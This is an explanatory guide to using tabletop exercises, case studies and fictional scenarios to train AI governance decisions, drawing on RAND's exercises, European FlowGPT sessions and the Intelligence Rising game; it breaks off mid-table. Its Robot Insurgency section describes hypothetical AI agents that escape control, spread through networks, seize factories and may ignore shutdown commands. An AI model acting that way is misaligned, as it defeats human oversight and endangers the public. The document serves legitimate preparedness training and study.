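# Tabletop exercises, case studies and fictional scenarios for training AI governance decisions

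## What the methods are and how to choose between them

Officials, company staff and students who expect to make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can practise them first. A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to a fictional situation as it unfolds. A case study presents a documented real episode so that learners face the decision knowing only what the people involved knew at the time. A fictional scenario is a written story of how events might go, with named actors and dated steps. Armies, an oil company and business schools developed these methods long before AI policy existed, and AI governance has taken them up quickly. RAND, an American policy research institute, says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises.

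### One decision, presented three ways

Suppose a company has released a powerful general-purpose model, criminals seem able to misuse it, and an official has to decide whether to restrict it. The only detailed assessment of the risk comes from the company.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes tabletop exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty at a time, played the members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the cabinet's own government had funded the model's developer. The cabinet had no reliable way to evaluate the model independently, so it depended on risk assessments that the developer supplied voluntarily and had an incentive to slant. Acting against the company also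 meant admitting a failure of governance. Exercises like this require officials to commit to a view in front of colleagues before they have all the facts.

A teacher could build a case study on a similar choice from the events of June 2026. On 12 June the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both down for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig summarized what each side had said by then. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The teacher would stop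 there, ask learners to decide, and only then reveal that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A good companion case is the administration's request that same month that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Security worries lay behind both interventions, and a class could usefully discuss why one was an order and the other a request.

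A fictional scenario describes specific people, dates and events. For example, a deputy minister might read the developer's assessment in March 2029 and decide not to impose any restrictions. The story would then follow what the company, its competitors and foreign governments do over the next two years. Readers don't make any decisions, but they can examine the chain of causes and dispute any link in it. Published scenarios are similarly detailed. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, describes a story by European AI researchers in which the U.S. vice president calls the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany in 2031. The U.S. government wants control of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and will otherwise cut Europe off from American computing power.

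### The parts of an exercise

A role is the position a participant speaks for, such as interior minister or head of a company's safety team, together with its interests and powers. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, notes that role-playing games usually give everyone the same opening situation and give each role a separate document with its objectives, capabilities and red lines.

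Play runs in turns, or rounds, each representing a stated period of fictional time. A turn might cover about a week in some crises, or a year or two in games about the long run. An inject is new information given to players during play that forces a decision. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes an exercise with a typical sequence of escalating injects. It starts with an ambiguous trigger and some early criticism. The suspect material then moves to other platforms, something appears to confirm it, and pressure to react builds. At every step, players must state how confident they are and what evidence would change their assessment.

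The facilitator presents the situation, leads the discussion and keeps time. Someone must also adjudicate, or decide what happens as a result of the players' actions. The shortest exercises hardly need this. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) use the term "decision games" for short exercises in which players answer questions about a prompt and defend their reasoning, but their answers don't affect what follows. In longer exercises, the facilitator may decide outcomes directly, roll dice, or use a matrix that weighs an action by the resources behind it. Where players might distrust the facilitator, organisers appoint separate adjudicators, known as a white cell.

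Adjudication, the way an exercise's outcomes are decided, affects what people can learn from it. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) report on two years of games about AI, most of them free-form, and acknowledge that outcomes in the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's model of the world. If a treaty collapses in such a game, players may learn only that the facilitator expects treaties to collapse.

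The debrief, a structured discussion of what the players decided and why, gives some protection against this. Avin and colleagues use it to reveal what the facilitator kept hidden and to record the players' disagreements with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Organisers then often write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. One common recommendation is a playbook, a response plan that sets out who does what when a trigger is met.

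Case studies and fictional scenarios have fewer parts than tabletop exercises. A case has a decision-maker, a set of background documents and a stopping point, and the class discussion largely serves as the debrief. A fictional scenario needs actors with motives and steps specific enough for readers to dispute.

### Two distinctions that matter in practice

Tabletop exercises come in two main forms. In a crisis exercise, one group, such as a cabinet, responds to a prepared crisis, as in the FlowGPT sessions. Their second turn introduced a competing model with equal capabilities and few safeguards. This one was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it, so ministers lost the leverage they had held over a single developer. In a strategy game, several teams with conflicting goals act on one another over many turns. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced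 AI, has two teams playing states and two playing technology companies, and all four commit their moves before seeing anyone else's. A strategy game can therefore have a team pursue the developer's goals, which a cabinet in a crisis exercise can only discuss.

People also confuse scenarios with forecasts. A forecast states how likely an outcome is, and later events can be evidence against it. A scenario describes a course of events that is plausible but not necessarily likely, which is how Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain its use in planning. Each added detail makes the story easier to examine but less probable as a whole. The two can overlap. *AI 2027*, a widely read story of very rapid AI progress, drew on its authors' own forecasts, and many readers took its dates to be the main point. People can mistake exercises for forecasts too. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank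 at Stanford University, hold that wargames cannot predict what will happen in a crisis, though they can help explain how and why a particular outcome came about.

### Where the methods come from

Modern wargames began in Prussia, where the staff officer Georg von Reisswitz introduced his *Kriegsspiel*, played with metal bars on maps, in the early 1800s (Play the Past, *War, What is it Good For?*). The British army took up wargaming later in the century. Between the two world wars, the U.S. Naval War College played games that influenced the tactics of the Pacific war. Advocates of gaming like to cite this success, but Bartels points out that it took years of repeated play, with staff who changed the set-up between runs and studied the results.

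In the mid-1950s RAND's Social Science Division applied the technique to foreign affairs and called it political gaming. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) valued it for education, for testing a strategy before it was tried in practice, and for finding problems that needed research. Most of the benefits claimed for AI exercises today are versions of these three.

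Scenario planning also has a connection to RAND, where Herman Kahn pioneered it in the 1960s. It became famous through Royal Dutch Shell, which had used scenarios in its planning and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. Articles by Shell planner Pierre Wack popularised the method in business in 1985. One firm's experience of one crisis shows that scenarios can help, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

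The case method developed separately, in classrooms. Christopher Columbus Langdell began teaching from court decisions at Harvard Law School in 1870. In the early twentieth century, Harvard Business School adapted the idea, replacing court decisions with written accounts of managers' problems.

### Four purposes

Organisers tend to promise everything at once. Four purposes are worth separating, because they pull the design in different directions.

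Some exercises let people practise a procedure. In June 2024 the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour simulation of an AI incident with other government bodies and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports one practical benefit, which was that the agency and the companies worked out whom to call in each other's organisations. This kind of exercise should use the plan and the people that a real incident would involve.

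Discovering gaps requires more surprise. The European officials in the FlowGPT sessions found that they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and they debated what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists missing capabilities identified over a series of exercises built on one scenario, including monitoring of how AI spreads and better early warning of biological threats. Such a list records what informed people noticed under pressure, but judging how much each gap would matter in a real crisis requires other evidence.

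Testing a policy means asking whether a rule would hold if people tried to get around it. Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University presented a method for this at a United Nations forum in July 2026. The session description, ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), says that tabletop exercises rehearse chains of decisions and that no equivalent exists for testing the policy or treaty clause itself. The distinction is sound, but the claim of novelty is too strong, because RAND's political gamers were already claiming to test strategies in 1959. Fiction can also test some aspects of a policy, with fewer resources. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, recommends writing out a scenario in which the proposed policy is in force. The central check is whether every actor in the story has already taken the actions that serve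 it best. If a country signs an AI treaty and never looks for a way out of it, the writer has probably stopped thinking about incentives. The writer then asks "what if" questions, such as what happens if making AI systems safe turns out to be much harder than expected.

The last purpose, changing what people take seriously, is the hardest to achieve. Several prominent pandemic exercises before COVID-19 anticipated both the events and the policy obstacles that followed. In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty calls them an ironic historical footnote because they neither prompted preparation nor guided the response.

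### Bartels's four types of policy game

In 2020, Bartels further divided games meant to inform policy by the kind of information the organisers want from them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise this classification.

A system exploration game draws out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one four times with players advising the U.S. president during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that had escaped control. This identified attribution, or establishing who or what is behind an attack, as the crux of the problem.

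An alternative conditions game varies the circumstances and compares the decisions. For example, some groups might face the FlowGPT crisis with a model that its developer can switch off, and others with an open-weight model from the start. The European sessions gave both situations to the same people in sequence. This helped discussion but weakened the comparison, because the players had already argued through the first situation when they reached the second. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* proposes an exercise that is closer to an alternative conditions game. It would run the same sequence of injects under three methods of analysis and compare the resulting decisions.

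Innovation games are used to find options outside the status quo. In an AI example, players would have the developer's self-assessment and no authority to demand more, and would have to work out how to get better information within a week. The FlowGPT sessions produced one such answer, which was to use public funding and procurement as leverage over what developers disclose. Bartels doubts that a single session yields much real innovation, because the Naval War College needed so many.

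In an evaluation game, the organisers judge what players do against a standard of what they should do. For example, teams could play under a draft treaty that requires states to report dangerous AI incidents within three days. The standard might be that states report every incident to the other parties on time, even when doing so harms their own interests. Organisers have to write the standard down before play begins, or they will be tempted to fit it to whatever happened.

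The typology covers exercises for discovering gaps and testing a policy quite well. It is less useful for exercises meant to drill a procedure or change minds, because their success depends on what participants learn or come to believe, and the organisers may not need to collect any data on policy.

### Why AI governance attracts these methods

Case studies depend on precedents, and AI governance has few. Greenberg Traurig described the June 2026 order against Anthropic as the first known American use of export controls of its kind, so the officials involved had no earlier case to study. Precedents are accumulating, and that month's episodes make case teaching more practical than it was a few years ago. But nobody can write a case study about a large-scale loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot readily be stopped, so training for one has to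 rely on invented situations.

Speed also matters. The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days, much less time than a legislature needs to hold hearings. Smith and colleagues think the U.S. government is unlikely to be able to deal with very advanced AI mainly through rules made in advance, and they expect policy to develop through crises and particular incidents. If they are right, officials will make much of their policy in the conditions that a crisis exercise imitates.

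Decisions about AI are also split between companies and states. The Commerce Department's order concerned foreigners, but the company responded with a shutdown that affected every customer. The policy scholar Edward Parson, whose criteria Avin and colleagues adopt, holds that role-play suits problems where outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong adds the conditions that large changes and conflict between the decision-makers are expected. AI governance meets all of these conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that assigned players to U.S. government departments and other bodies and gave them ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory.

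Scarce precedent is a reason to use exercises, but it also makes their results hard to check. Rich Girven of RAND presents exercises as a source of structured feedback in a field that is still largely speculative. That feedback comes from the other participants. When there is no real episode for comparison, designers can build their own assumptions into a scenario and then mistake them for findings when the players repeat them.

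### Choosing a method

The choice of method should depend first on its purpose, then on the time and budget available. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while narrower ones tend to produce specific hypotheses. A classroom mini-game such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, takes ten to fifteen minutes and teaches one idea about incentives. A decision game takes an hour or two. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take over a year to plan. More elaborate games also risk leaving beginners convinced of something false that happened to work in play.

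Some questions suit none of these methods. Bartels, writing in War on the Rocks, warns that a game cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. Similarly, an official cannot learn from an exercise whether a real model is dangerous, because the designers decide how dangerous the fictional one is.

The times and numbers below for crisis exercises and strategy games are based on the examples above and on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, which averaged between four and five hours. Those for case studies and fictional scenarios are rough estimates.

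| Purpose | Method | Time and people needed | What it can show about incentives | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise a procedure | Crisis exercise using the organisation's own playbook | Two to four hours; 10–20 people, ideally those who hold the real jobs; a facilitator and a note-taker | Who waits for someone else to act, and who avoids owning a decision | Whether the playbook would suit a different crisis |
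| Discover gaps | Crisis exercise, repeated with different groups | About two hours a run; 10–20 people; several runs | Where a government depends on a company that gains by saying little | How likely the crisis is, or which gap would matter most |
| Test a policy on paper | Fictional scenario, challenged with "what if" questions | One or two writers and a few critics; days to weeks | Which actors would profit from evading the rule | Moves that neither writer nor critics thought of |
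| Test a policy against opponents | Strategy game with a standard fixed in advance | Half a day a game; about four teams; months of design for a new game | How competitors exploit a rule once others are exploiting it too | Whether real governments and companies would play the same way |
| Test a policy against the past | Case study | One class and an evening's reading; one teacher | What people did with real money and careers at stake | What would have followed from the other choice |
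| Change what people take seriously | Fictional scenario for a wide audience; strategy game for a few senior people | An hour or two of reading, or half a day of play | How steps that each look sensible to the person taking them can end badly for everyone | How probable the story is, or whether anyone will act on it |

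## Running a crisis exercise for officials

RAND's method for running crisis exercises about AI began in exercises about nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the U.S. Air Force, all built on scenarios in which someone used nuclear weapons. More than 200 people from government, Congress, the armed forces, the press and research organisations worked out how the United States should respond. The designers wanted to know which issues would come up and which policies people in Washington were likely to consider.

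In 1995 RAND applied the method to cyberattacks, using a fictional conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) thought the method suited a subject that was very new and technically hard for policymakers, who had to learn the basics quickly before they could discuss strategy.

Advanced AI fits that description too, and RAND now uses the Day After method in its Infinite Potential series. The exercises are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. When Girven reviewed the series, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about thirteen players per session.

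### Choosing the question, the people and the date

In the Robot Insurgency exercises, Smith and colleagues wanted to learn what players would struggle to understand, what capabilities they would wish they had, and which playbooks they would want already written. A government can use each kind of answer to prepare for a crisis. For example, if players cannot choose a response without knowing who launched an attack, the government can invest in identifying attackers faster.

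Asking players which capabilities they wish they had assumes that something is missing, which makes it hard for a group to report that existing arrangements were adequate. Players also don't have to say which capability they would give up to fund another. An agency making a budget decision needs a narrower question, such as which of two capabilities changes what players do.

The format takes ten to sixteen participants. Smith and colleagues set ten as the minimum and scheduled a session only when they were confident that at least that many people with varied professional backgrounds would attend. They wanted variety because nobody knows which parts of government AGI would affect, and people with different experience notice different problems. They first recruited officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. They then recruited from agencies with national security duties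 that AGI might affect, and added policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and people recommended by invitees and RAND experts. They mixed technical and non-technical policymakers because both would probably help decide the response to a real crisis.

Recruiting by interest and recommendation tends to fill the room with people who already think AI matters a great deal, which can change the results. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of another scenario in the series, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has achieved AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Players who stressed safety were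 willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. They all faced the same crisis, so the advice a group gives the president may depend heavily on whom the organisers invited. Organisers can check for this by privately asking each player before play begins how they rate the two dangers.

Day After exercises about AGI are set 12 to 18 months in the future. The designers chose this short interval because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to explore what a near-term crisis could look like. Players assume that politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today unless the scenario specifies a change. This avoids a long briefing about an invented world, but it can pair an AI far more capable than any existing system with defences that have not improved. Scenarios also go out of date. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 and early 2026, so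 anyone running it now has to move the date and check whether each weakness in the story still exists.

Finally, the organizers prepare a set of courses of action, which they give to players as if the players' own staffs had drawn them up. Without these, a group could easily spend the whole session inventing a response. Smith and colleagues adjusted the options slightly from one run to the next to sharpen the discussion.

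### Two turns in two hours

In the Robot Insurgency sessions, players formed the Principals Committee of the U.S. National Security Council, in which the heads of departments agree on advice for the president. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Players represented the interests and responsibilities of an office without imitating anyone who had held it, which a newcomer can do without preparation. This light role-playing probably also softens the rivalry between departments, because a player who gives way on behalf of the Treasury does not have to explain it to Treasury staff afterward. For some groups, RAND drops the roles and asks people to draw on their own expertise, which may produce better technical discussion but leaves nobody responsible for a decision.

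A subject-matter expert opens each turn with a briefing, presenting intelligence reports and public information and answering questions. The designer has to decide how freely the expert may answer. If the expert improvises, different groups will get different facts, but sticking to a script may leave players stuck on a detail. A written list of likely questions with agreed answers is a sensible compromise.

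The facilitator then leads the group through its objectives, its options and what might follow from each option. In turn two the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it develops in a direction nobody expected. Players discuss what to do now. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their decisions from turn one, and they find out which of those decisions rested on a guess.

The designers write turn two in advance, so it is the same whatever the group did in turn one. A group that recommended disconnecting half the country's networks hears the same news as a group that recommended waiting. This keeps the runs comparable, and nobody has to judge what each decision would have caused, but no group learns whether its decision would have worked.

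RAND kept the format to two hours, with no reading beforehand, so that it could run each scenario many times with different kinds of people. With thirteen players, that leaves about nine minutes each, less the time taken by briefings and the facilitator's questions. Players can choose a direction in that time, but they can't work out who would carry it out, under what legal authority, or what to do when a company refuses.

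Some sessions end with backcasting, in which players go back to before the crisis and consider what could have prevented it or limited the damage. Older versions of the Day After game gave this a full third period of play. The Robot Insurgency runs suggest that backcasting is worth keeping even when a session overruns. Players there wanted shutdown switches in robots and other networked machines. In two runs, players used backcasting to think through how such switches would be introduced, and concerns about security and civil rights came up. A switch that can stop every delivery robot in a city would attract hackers and give whoever controls it a good deal of power. People are more likely to notice these risks when they are planning to install the switch than when they urgently need to use it.

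### From notes to findings

A dedicated notetaker records the issues players struggle with, the capabilities and playbooks they ask for, and the needs they only imply. RAND analysts who watched the session then review the notes and compare them across runs. Recording implied needs catches what players took for granted, but it also lets the analysts' own views into the results. Notetakers should therefore mark which needs players stated and which the notetakers inferred.

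Running an exercise several times helps to separate one group's quirks from reactions that many groups share. Shenk and colleagues ran their scenario, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, ten times with 119 people. Four runs, or even ten, are too few for statistics, and Smith and colleagues are waiting for many more before judging which policies are best. Revising the material between runs can improve the exercise, but it also makes the runs harder to compare. Molander and colleagues changed their cyberattack scenario throughout its six runs and used each version to refine their concepts.

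Comparing scenarios helps show how much players' decisions depend on the particular crisis. In RAND's nuclear exercises, players leaned towards staying out of a war in South Asia and a breakdown of control over the former Soviet arsenal, because neither put vital American interests at immediate risk. They mostly favoured military engagement in the Korean and Middle Eastern scenarios. If RAND had run only the Korean scenario, its analysts might have concluded that Washington was ready to intervene in nuclear crises generally.

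### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The groups were very different.

| Group | Principals, past or present | Government staff, past or present | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

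Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience, and the third was mostly junior analysts. The written description of the groups implies that all four included principals, but the count of principals in the third group is zero.

Turn one begins after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and nobody knows who is responsible. There are reports of similar attacks around the world.

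Players in every run argued about who was responsible for the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and thought the United States would need to act forcefully to stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system had escaped control, they thought the United States and China would have to work together at once to lock down networks before it spread.

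Smith and colleagues call these responses mutually exclusive. The sharpest conflict is between the response to China and the other two, since a coalition against terrorists and a joint effort against a rogue AI both need Chinese help. If a president sends forces towards Taiwan and learns a week later that an AI was responsible, he or she has to ask for help from a government that now expects an American attack. Waiting for proof is also risky if China is responsible and about to strike again. Players in every run worried about further attacks, and uncertainty about those attacks pushed groups towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

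Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these no-regret options, but isolating a data centre also cuts off whoever depends on it. Players themselves asked for better estimates of the economic and social effects of emergency measures.

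In turn two, set a week later, investigators confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players asked for insight into the agents' goals so they could try to talk to them. They also asked for rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and for ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the chaos.

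The table below gives the main requests from both turns, with the number of runs in which they came up.

| What players wanted | Runs | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Fast analysis of an AI-enabled attack and who was behind it | All four | Much of the expertise is in AI companies |
| A way to shut down selected machines and control systems | All four | Many manufacturers, some of them foreign, would have to cooperate, and a compromised machine might ignore the command |
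| Backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care | All four | The existing systems might be beyond recovery |
| Ways to attack the rogue AI | All four | Ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and players did not know what would work |
| Plans for working with other countries, including a back channel to China | All four | Diplomats could hardly set these up during the crisis |
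| A playbook for developing AI-based cyberdefences quickly | All four, from at least some players | The work would have to continue under attack |
| A plan for communicating with the public | Two | Players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspect machines |
| Secure communications | One | The AI would probably have compromised ordinary networks |

The number of runs in which a point came up is a poor guide to its importance. All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but only one pointed out that the AI in the scenario would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they planned to use. If that group was right, most of the other requests depend on the item at the bottom of the table. A good after-action report should therefore highlight observations that would undermine the rest of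 the plan, even if only one person made them.

### The FlowGPT cabinets

The European exercises applied the same method to a crisis in which the government has a stake in the company causing the problem. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir and colleagues wanted to give senior officials practical experience of risks described in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review. Each group had fifteen to twenty officials, more than most groups in the American series, and no analysts had to stand in for officials.

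The fictional government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer as a national champion, so restricting the model would do economic as well as political damage. This made it more dangerous for the cabinet to rely on the developer's risk assessments, because the company had a reason to play down the danger and a minister who had announced the funding had a reason to believe the company. Another assessment would then be the comfortable choice for both, even while the attacks continued.

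In Two Moonshots, the company has the opposite incentive. It wants state support, so it gains by making its model sound more powerful than it may be. Players had to judge that claim too, and Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself. A government without its own evaluators can therefore be misled into overestimating or underestimating a model's power, depending on what the company needs.

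Once the open-weight rival appeared in turn two of the European exercises, criminals could switch to it. Restrictions on FlowGPT would then harm the national champion without doing much to stop the attacks. Shenk and colleagues heard players debate a related question about biological weapons, whether to restrict AI models or focus on the particular groups trying to misuse them. An open-weight model strengthens the case for focusing on the groups, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

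It also strengthens the case for defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. The European officials found that their national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were, and they could not decide what to protect first. Their proposals ranged from limiting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on important systems.

Officials also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a small group of trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, so participants wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They found specific advice for the people and organisations most at risk more useful than a general public warning or silence. They also discussed how governments could use the money and political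 attention the emergency brought to make lasting preparations.

### How the design gets into the findings

The main recommendation from Robot Insurgency was to get better at attributing attacks. But the designers had withheld the attacker's identity and asked about attribution in turn one, so players were bound to discuss it. Players also could not find one strong response that suited every suspect. This result is more informative, because nobody had asked them to show it and it explains why a delay in attribution would do so much harm.

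Prepared options have a similar effect. In the published outline of Robot Insurgency, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems in turn one, and every group then discussed shutdowns. Thirty years earlier, most players in the exercises that Molander and colleagues ran thought that shutting down infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that it was possible. AI agents that spread by themselves may justify a different answer, or the outline may have encouraged one. The published results don't show which. The Robot Insurgency players' own additions to the idea are better evidence of their thinking. They doubted that a general shutdown was feasible and asked for a way to switch off only the most dangerous systems.

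In a clearer example from Molander and colleagues' own report, the designers introduced the idea of a minimum essential information infrastructure, a protected core of systems, laws and incentives that would keep the country running during an attack. Players found the idea very attractive, although they were unsure how to achieve it, and the report then recommended studying its feasibility. Their enthusiasm is useful to know about, but it does not show that they would have come up with the idea themselves. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for the group's own ideas before handing out the prepared options, or by leaving the options out of one run in three.

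A facilitator can steer a group without meaning to. In the Robot Insurgency sessions, the timekeeper also played the National Security Advisor, so a question such as "what would you shut down?" could sound like guidance from the president's office. A fixed list of neutral questions and a separate timekeeper both help.

Players in these exercises can also assume that the crisis is real, because they have been invited to spend two hours on it, and turn two of Robot Insurgency removes any remaining doubt. Real officials would first have to decide whether a strange report deserved a meeting at all. Molander and colleagues identified this difficulty in 1995, when they found no adequate way to tell a strategic cyberattack from an accident, ordinary espionage or thrill-seeking hackers. Officials who only practise real emergencies may learn to act quickly without learning when to hold back. Organisers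 could write an alternative turn two in which the AI explanation turns out to be wrong, and not tell players which version they will get. Withholding the scenario's title would also help, since "Robot Insurgency" reveals that AI is the cause.

Analysts are much easier to recruit than the principals they represent and may know more about AI, but they are less likely to know what a department can actually do. Players in Robot Insurgency did not have a strong understanding of which infrastructure needed protection, and they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Smith and colleagues say they invited officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community, but they do not name Homeland Security. The players may have identified a gap in the government's knowledge, or the people who knew may have been absent.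 Organisers could find out by asking the department afterwards. They should also publish results separately for officials and analysts, which Smith and colleagues do not do.

The Robot Insurgency groups also lacked company representatives. They consisted of officials and researchers, yet several of their main requests relied on AI laboratories and robot manufacturers helping at short notice. The 1995 cyberattack exercises had included people from the telecommunications and information systems industries, who could object when officials assumed too much. It would take little to add one or two company engineers to any of these sessions.

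Smith and colleagues plan to test some of the players' requests in later runs. Players might start with the ability to attribute the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, and the designers could see how much each helps. Other groups might receive a finished playbook and try to improve it. These tests would be more useful than only collecting requests, particularly if the designers hold the rest of the scenario constant.

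Players in a crisis exercise are all on the same side and face no opponent, so all four Robot Insurgency groups could agree that Chinese cooperation was vital without hearing what Beijing would want in return. A facilitator can announce that China will help only if American forces withdraw from the region, but the players are then responding to the facilitator's guess about China's terms.

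## Running a game between competing governments and companies

In a strategy game, organisers can find out what Beijing would want in return for its help by asking someone to play Beijing. The best documented strategy game about AI is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, thought of it after joining a three-person role-play about AI in Oxford in 2017. That role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. The early games were free-form, but Avin and colleagues at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University later wrote rules for what each team owns and how its research advances. CSER reports that the rules made games more consistent and that running one now takes less expertise.

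### How the rules create incentives

The usual teams are the U.S. government, the Chinese government, Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese technology company Tencent, with two or three people on each. Every team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. Its number of AI researchers, called talent, also represents its data and computing power.

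A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. Teams negotiate, then choose two policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty proposal to a naval blockade. The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require at least one action to be public. The other can be secret, and so can a team's research. Limiting teams to two actions makes attention scarce. A government that uses one on misinformation and the other on an election campaign has no action left for a treaty, even if its players want one.

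Teams must assign all their researchers each turn. Technologies sit on two tracks, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each track has four levels. The top-level technologies are AGI and an alternative called comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialised systems that could transform society just as much. An early technology, the general language model, gives its owner an extra researcher and unlocks a product that adds to the budget and a propaganda tool that adds to soft power. The extra researcher and budget support further research, so a team that pauses falls behind and may never catch up.

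New technologies also create problems, such as unemployment, which teams can use actions to reduce. If they don't, a shared score for global stability falls. The score starts at seven out of ten and is often down to two or three by the fourth turn.

A team can win by safely developing one of the top-level technologies or by leading every other team by three points in any of the four scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team deploys top-level AI without enough safety work. Only the winner benefits from winning, but an accident harms all four teams, which is the basic incentive problem in an AI race. The full-turn rule gives the other teams one last chance to stop a leader, so a team is most at risk of attack just before it wins.

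The facilitator settles uncertain actions with six-sided dice, and a five or six counts as a success. In the version Avin and colleagues described in 2020, a team rolled one die for each researcher on a project.

### One turn, with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, but the rules are close to those of the real game. Alphabet has everything it needs to deploy AGI. Its players care only about avoiding a disaster and would be happy for Tencent to win. The facilitator tells them that their system has a 70% chance of being safe if they deploy it now, or 90% if they spend this turn on safety research and deploy it next turn.

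Tencent is missing one technology. If its researchers find it this turn, Tencent will deploy next turn, and its system has only a 40% chance of being safe.

If Alphabet deploys now and its system is safe, the game ends before Tencent can deploy. If Alphabet waits and Tencent's research succeeds, both companies deploy next turn. Each system then needs its own safety roll, and everyone loses if either fails, so the chance of a good ending is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. If Alphabet held back at that point, the chance would rise only to 40%.

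The right choice depends on how many researchers Tencent has secretly assigned to the missing technology. Each researcher gives Tencent one die to roll, and Tencent needs only one success.

| Tencent researchers on the missing technology | Chance that Tencent can deploy next turn | Chance of a good ending if Alphabet waits | Chance of a good ending if Alphabet deploys now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 70% |
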